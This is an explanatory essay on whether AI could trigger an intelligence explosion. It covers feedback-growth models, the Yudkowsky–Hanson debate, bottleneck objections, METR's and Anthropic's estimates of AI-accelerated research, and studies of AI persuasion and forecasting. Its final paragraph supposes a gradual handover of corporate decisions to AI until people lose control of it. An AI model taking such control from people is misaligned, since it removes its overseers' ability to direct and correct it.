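A machine that is twice as capable improves 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5. In the table, k is 1, and capability starts at 1 in each case and increases by C^r once a year.

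| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| r = 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 76 | 740 |

Capability doubles in the first year in every row. With r at 0.5, yearly growth then declines, reaching 36 per cent in the fifth year. With r at 1, it stays at 100 per cent, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r at 1.5, it rises to 872 per cent in the fifth year. If the machine with r at 1.5 improved continuously instead of once a year, its capability would be 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite after two years. No real machine could become infinitely capable, so r would have to fall before then. CITP's blog series also rules out infinite growth and adds that exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but slowly.

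All three machines eventually pass any fixed level. The slowest reaches a capability of 100 in year 20, and the exponential one reaches it in year 7. Machines could therefore overtake people even if r is well below 1. The value of r matters mainly to those who predict a sudden break. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to an r of at least 1, provided each generation takes no longer than the last.

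On a logarithmic scale, which Epoch's index resembles, growth follows a straight line when r is 1, bends upward when r is higher and bends downward when r is lower. The index's fairly straight record doesn't show that r is about 1, because rapid growth in people and chips can keep the line straight even when the feedback is weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. They therefore ask whether progress would accelerate if people and computing power stopped growing, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

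Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a system's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Suppose effort grows in proportion to capability, and the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to the power r. If resistance stays constant, r is 1. If resistance doubles whenever capability doubles, the increases in effort and resistance cancel and r is 0. If resistance halves instead, r is 2.

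Bostrom's ratio also explains why r might rise over time. Suppose people supply 99 units of effort and machines supply 1. Doubling the machines' contribution raises the total by 1 per cent. Once people and machines supply 50 units each, the same doubling raises it by 50 per cent. Past progress, which came mostly from human effort, is therefore a poor guide to what happens after machines do most of the work. The ratio is limited as a forecasting tool because neither effort nor resistance has an agreed unit, and anyone can explain a slowdown afterwards by saying that resistance rose.

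### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias, and a 2013 book collects the exchange. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden, local takeoff, in which a single project improves its AI so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind, possibly within weeks. Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and widely shared.

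Yudkowsky's main argument was that a machine rewriting its own code could use its intelligence to improve that intelligence directly, as no earlier process had. Evolution improved brains, which did not redesign evolution in turn, and people could not use science and writing to rebuild their own brains. He compared this feedback to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where a small difference in strength can have an enormous effect. If each splitting atom sets off slightly fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off slightly more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability you get by using thinking ability to build better thinkers. He thought human evolution was encouraging evidence about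 these returns, since our ancestors became far more capable with brains that grew only three- or fourfold.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving its own tools that it outgrows the world economy. Few investors would believe such a company's plan. He compared UberTool to the laboratory of the inventor Douglas Engelbart, which in the 1960s used its own computer tools to develop better ones. The laboratory produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never came close to outgrowing everyone else. Hanson thought most useful knowledge consists of many small pieces found by different people, so a project that tried to produce them all itself would fall behind rivals that bought, copied and shared them. Yudkowsky replied that minds with different designs may be unable to swap parts, and that chimpanzees did not share in the improvements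 to human brains.

AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies build leading models by similar methods, and doing so takes thousands of people and billions of dollars. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was describing what happens once machines do most of the research. Companies now use powerful models internally for months before competitors can access them, which slightly favours his view.

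### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad raises two main doubts, about diminishing returns and bottlenecks. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If improving machine intelligence gets harder in the same way, an intelligence explosion would need an ever-growing research effort to keep its pace.

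Defenders can accept this and reply that the research effort would grow, because the machines are themselves researchers, unlike the chips of the 1970s. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Tom Davidson of Forethought Research's argument that perhaps fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI, and that a company with an AI as good as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. The article cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, though Davidson thinks far larger gains are possible. This reply makes an intelligence explosion possible but not necessarily likely, because the number of useful copies would still have to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

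Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. This objection is weaker than it seems, because chess skill is measured in Elo ratings, which work like a logarithmic scale, so even exponential improvement looks linear.

The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. A process that needs several steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows, an effect that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

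speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

How much faster a job gets done depends on the share of the work that machines speed up and how many times faster they make it. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. If machines did 90 per cent of the job instantly, it would still go only ten times as fast. According to The Decoder, checking code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people still do it.

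Computing power, as well as people, could be a bottleneck. Researchers need it to train models that test their ideas, and some better algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

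Defenders reply that a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary even if it went no further, and that machines may eventually take over the slow steps too. Computing power is harder to increase, because chip factories take time to build however good the programming is. But better models can earn the industry more money to buy chips, so they also help increase computing power, though more slowly than they improve code.

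### How much AI research machines do

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI's part in research. It had its own models rate how much of its AI research Claude did, and reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives the figure for March as 1 per cent and explains that people supervised this work only by setting its general direction. The increase is probably too steep for rating errors alone to explain. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest went at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

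OpenAI made a similar claim the same month, announcing that it had built an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The name fits the evidence fairly well, since Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention.

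The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI values the agents, since companies don't usually increase spending that quickly on tools they consider useless. It is weaker evidence about how much the agents contribute, because a company may also spend heavily in the hope of results.

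METR has tested how well agents do research on their own, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500, though it considers its estimate of the cost very uncertain. It then had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend. Human researchers would gain about 4 per cent for that sum, so an agent that spent it all would have to gain more to be cheaper. The Decoder reports that agents had made only small contributions so far.

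Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly, but its early pace doesn't show how fast it will pick higher up. Each new model can reach a little higher, so keeping up the pace depends on its reach growing faster than the low branches empty.

### Whether progress has sped up

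In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold, and in September it again found no sustained twofold acceleration. In November METR, an outside group, reached a higher estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

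METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

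The disagreement with Anthropic is smaller than it sounds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

There are better reasons for caution about METR's estimate:

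- The answer depends on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.
- Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 did not include them.
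- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at everything else. METR also warns that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

The unreleased models are the most important evidence on whether progress has accelerated or only jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in May that Mythos might owe its lead to an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not repeat. METR has since examined Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

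Ruling out computing power as the cause of the acceleration doesn't establish that AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. It also says that people using AI as an assistant contribute more than agents working alone, which explains how research could go twice as fast when Claude leads only a quarter of it.

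Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR has at least been willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already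 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Two years of progress in one year is an important change, but by AI Impacts' method it is a discontinuity of only one year, far below the group's ten-year threshold.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace also doesn't mean that r has passed 1. Suppose that every improvement people make leads, through better research tools, to another half as large, which leads to another half as large again, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Feedback of this strength would eventually double the pace of progress, but the pace would then stay at that level for as long as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power kept growing at their usual rates.

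Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the real feedback is stronger than that. They multiply three quantities. If the product is greater than 1, acceleration sustains itself.

1. The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this to 1.
2. The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on Epoch's index. This is the least certain of the three.
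3. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. A model trained with 1 per cent more efficient algorithms gains about 0.065 points on the index.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. The paper estimates it by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The feedback is about 0.6 of the required strength, and the paper concludes that it is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

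This result is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate cited in the paper, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

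Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures in Cunningham's paper imply a factor of less than two. Much of this gap could come from the estimate of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. If AI made them only 1.4 times as productive, the paper's own method would put the factor at about seven, in the middle of Naam's range. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's other arguments: agents still automate only short stretches of research, faster progress will need exponentially more money and computing power, and in September he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's November report weakens the last argument but not the others.

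Self-reports are a poor way to settle the matter. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, a doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it.

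METR's own experiments justify its scepticism. In early 2025 it randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent for programmers who had taken part before and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment.

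Even feedback above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each costing $1 million, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that part free, the total cost falls by half, and AI can't reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. They also think progress might accelerate in mathematics and programming but remain slow on tasks where success is hard to judge.

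The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how far this kind of progress can go. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went quickly from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem. The comparison is fair for improvements that an agent can test in minutes, since a computer can also check a formal proof quickly. It is less convincing for a new way of training the largest models, because nobody knows whether the method works until someone has paid for a large experiment. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find too.

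### What would show a break

Several people with a close view of the evidence think governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before that evidence is conclusive. In the September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others warned that years of progress might happen in months. According to InfoCom, they reason that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* adds that they expect AI to be able, within the next few years, to take over research projects that last months. They also accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion.

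The paper recommends that companies report the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, and how they divide their research spending. These figures are most useful together, because each one alone can rise without a break in the trend.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all of a company's code | The existing trend, since people may still choose, check and wait for experiments |
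| One model scores far above the trend | Possibly a break, but an unusually large training run could explain it |
| Claude leads most of Anthropic's research | More automation, with no direct evidence about speed |
| The pace doubles once and then stays level | A faster trend, with feedback too weak to sustain acceleration |
| The pace keeps rising while staff and computing power grow no faster than before | A break, with r above 1 |
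| The same happens at several companies and on tasks that are hard to check | A break that extends well beyond programming and benchmarks |

The difference between the fourth and fifth rows takes time to appear. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. If feedback doubled that pace, which then held steady, the annual gains might be 15, 30, 30 and 30. If the feedback sustained itself, they might be 15, 30, 60 and 120. The two series are identical for the first two years, and METR's data on the faster pace cover only one year.

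## Whether superhuman machines would be a fundamental change

Machines have played better chess than any human for about twenty years, and life outside chess has hardly changed. People who expect superhuman machines to matter far more usually argue that thinking is unlike any single skill, because it produces every other technology:

1. New technology comes from research, and research is mostly thinking.
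2. Machines that think better than people could do the research.
3. They could do much more of it, because programs are so easy to copy.
4. So every technology would improve faster, including technologies that have nothing to do with computers.

Two proposals from 2025 reach very different conclusions about this argument. One predicts a century of technological progress within a decade, and the other predicts that AI will spread through society about as gradually as electricity did.

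### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the total amount of thinking that goes into research. The human part grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's part could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

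The figures below apply these growth rates, using 4 per cent for people, to an invented starting point where human research effort is 100.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
| AI effort | 0.16 | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Total | 100 | 108 | 208 | 2,612 |

Total research effort rises by 8 per cent in the first year, nearly doubles in the second and grows more than twelvefold in the third. AI's effort grows at the same rate throughout, but it adds little to the total until it is about as large as the human effort. A steady trend in AI could therefore cause a sudden change in research as a whole.

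MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century running ten times as fast, so that the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thinking would not speed up, so they also imagine the real twentieth century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and questions about the rights of digital beings to arise faster than governments can deal with them, and recommend designing the necessary institutions in advance.

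The prediction depends on AI becoming able to substitute for human researchers. It could not yet do this in 2026, when people still set the priorities and had to step in on many of the longer tasks. The prediction also depends on trends that can't continue forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they run into limits on electricity and other resources.

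### AI as another electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They chose it to contrast with the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

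The main premise of *AI as Normal Technology* is that a technology affects society when people deploy it, not when somebody invents it. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate four stages in this process: a new method, such as language models; a product built on it, such as an AI code editor; early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps; and broader adaptation by society. Each stage has its own speed limit. A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

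Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if it keeps improving quickly. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They think machines that improve their own design would not change this forecast, because most obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the design.

They describe the core of their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Hardly anyone would deny that AI has to be used before it has effects. The claim that this will take decades is much stronger, and it is the one that conflicts with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view.

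Both proposals assume that institutions change slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a danger, because new technology would arrive before society was ready for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see it partly as protection, because much of the technology would have little effect until institutions adopted it. Who is right may depend on the technology. A hospital has to approve a new treatment before its patients benefit, but a criminal can use a new weapon without anyone's approval. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption. They make a separate argument about misuse, which is that society should be made more resilient to it.

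### Calculators and companies

Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and a large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do. A reader of Econlib (2013) counted computers, organisational competence and even pencil and paper as ways people already enhance their intelligence. If surpassing an individual were enough to cause a fundamental change, that change would already have happened.

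This objection is right that "better than any human" is not the important threshold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about the limit that population puts on the total amount of thinking. Calculators don't remove that limit because they do only one part of the work, and companies don't because they are made of people. A machine that beats everyone at chess doesn't remove it either, but a machine only as good as an average researcher would if copies were cheap enough.

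### What thinking can't speed up

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that research is mostly thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test. A machine that designed it instantly would only cut the total from ten years to eight.

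Better thinking can also make experiments more productive. If better designs raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Nobody knows how far machines can improve such odds, so the need for experiments limits the speed-up by an unknown amount.

Software is a useful test because it needs no laboratory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. A simple bottleneck could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56 per cent. Alternatively, some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.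 The downloads suggest a further limit, since people don't start using more programs just because programmers write more.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's description of how AI works today. They are weaker evidence about machines that could also do the testing, planning and selling, because the bottleneck in the study may be mostly work that people still do.

The same problem affects evidence from the whole economy. In the May post, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. They would expect this from a normal technology. But in the table of research effort, the total also grows by only 8 per cent in the year before AI catches up with people, so under both proposals the economy would look fairly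 ordinary at first.

### Persuasion

Superhuman machines would also matter less if people were already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

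The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results below show how far each group moved opinions compared with a non-political chat.

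| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, both before and after coaching for those who received it, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average.

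Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Under Chalmers's rule that speed is separate from intelligence, this experiment gives no reason to call the AI more intelligent than the coached debaters, although it persuaded people more without the limits.

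In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

None of this clearly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. Changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest. Giving money away comes closer, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and many donors presumably wanted to help children. The debaters also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, so they lacked the teams and tools that the prediction mentions. But the results are strong evidence against the broader idea that people are already about as persuasive as anything can be. Reading and typing speed are the sort of human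 limitation that Narayanan and Kapoor thought would rarely matter so much.

The effects also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A superhuman persuader may therefore change little in a single conversation. However, it could talk to millions of people repeatedly, and nobody has yet measured the effect of that.

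### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has a more specific basis. They suggested that the best human forecasters are close to the "irreducible error", the inaccuracy that remains because events are partly unpredictable. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is:

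p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects a score of 0.21, the lowest expected score anyone can achieve. Someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22.

New information can lower the best possible average, however. Suppose better polling showed that half of these "70 per cent" events had a 90 per cent chance and the other half a 50 per cent chance. The best possible average would then fall to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and expect advances in AI to make human forecasters better too. Scott Alexander had objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting accuracy, so they are unlikely to be near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit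 from huge amounts of computation.

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were probably as good as skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

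The Cup is impressive but doesn't settle the prediction. Its questions cover many subjects besides geopolitics, and its winner did not have to beat a team of trained forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he had little reason to play down the results. Parity on the institute's benchmark is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not do meaningfully better. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, treats both of their predictions as already falsified or about to be, which is too strong a claim about the forecasting prediction. But a clear AI lead over expert teams would now be much less surprising than in 2025.

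One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which is a more spectacular result but weaker evidence. Someone making only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so a few of them could do it by luck.

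In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander estimates how much better forecasts could get. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100, he puts professional human forecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He then supposes that the best AI will improve on people by as much as various earlier advances improved on what came before, including the growth of machines' lead in chess. This gives maximum scores of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, forecasters with those scores would on average raise the figure to 54, 56 and 62 per cent. Alexander admits that much of this is rough guesswork. He was responding to a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on sports results and film takings.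 He argues that sports are unusually hard to predict because organisers match teams evenly, and that the film models already included strong clues such as the number of screens.

Even a small gain in accuracy could be valuable to a government, but governments mostly need to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts believed the systems were still behind the best humans.

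Some limits would apply to any intelligence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that there are such limits on predicting the behaviour of a human brain. These limits weaken the argument that thinking is fundamental only if they also apply to research, and a strict limit on predicting elections is no reason to expect one on designing batteries or medicines.

### Fundamental without being sudden

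A fundamental change can be slow, as the spread of farming was. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 7 times as large after a century. At 5 per cent a year, it is about 131 times as large. No single year in the faster economy would look like a break with the year before, but people at the end of the century would live in a very different world. If AI raised the rate of progress by a similar amount, superhuman machines could transform human life even with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

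The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it says the more important question is whether AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that electricity was transformative too, and that they call it normal. AI would differ from electricity if it changed who makes the decisions. A forum discussion called *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* considers a world in which chief executives leave many decisions to AI, including high-level strategy. One participant points out that this might not require a single general intelligence, because executives could rely on many narrow systems. The change could take fifty years, with each company handing over a few more decisions because the machines' earlier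 ones had worked well. Although the change was gradual, people would then no longer control AI in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
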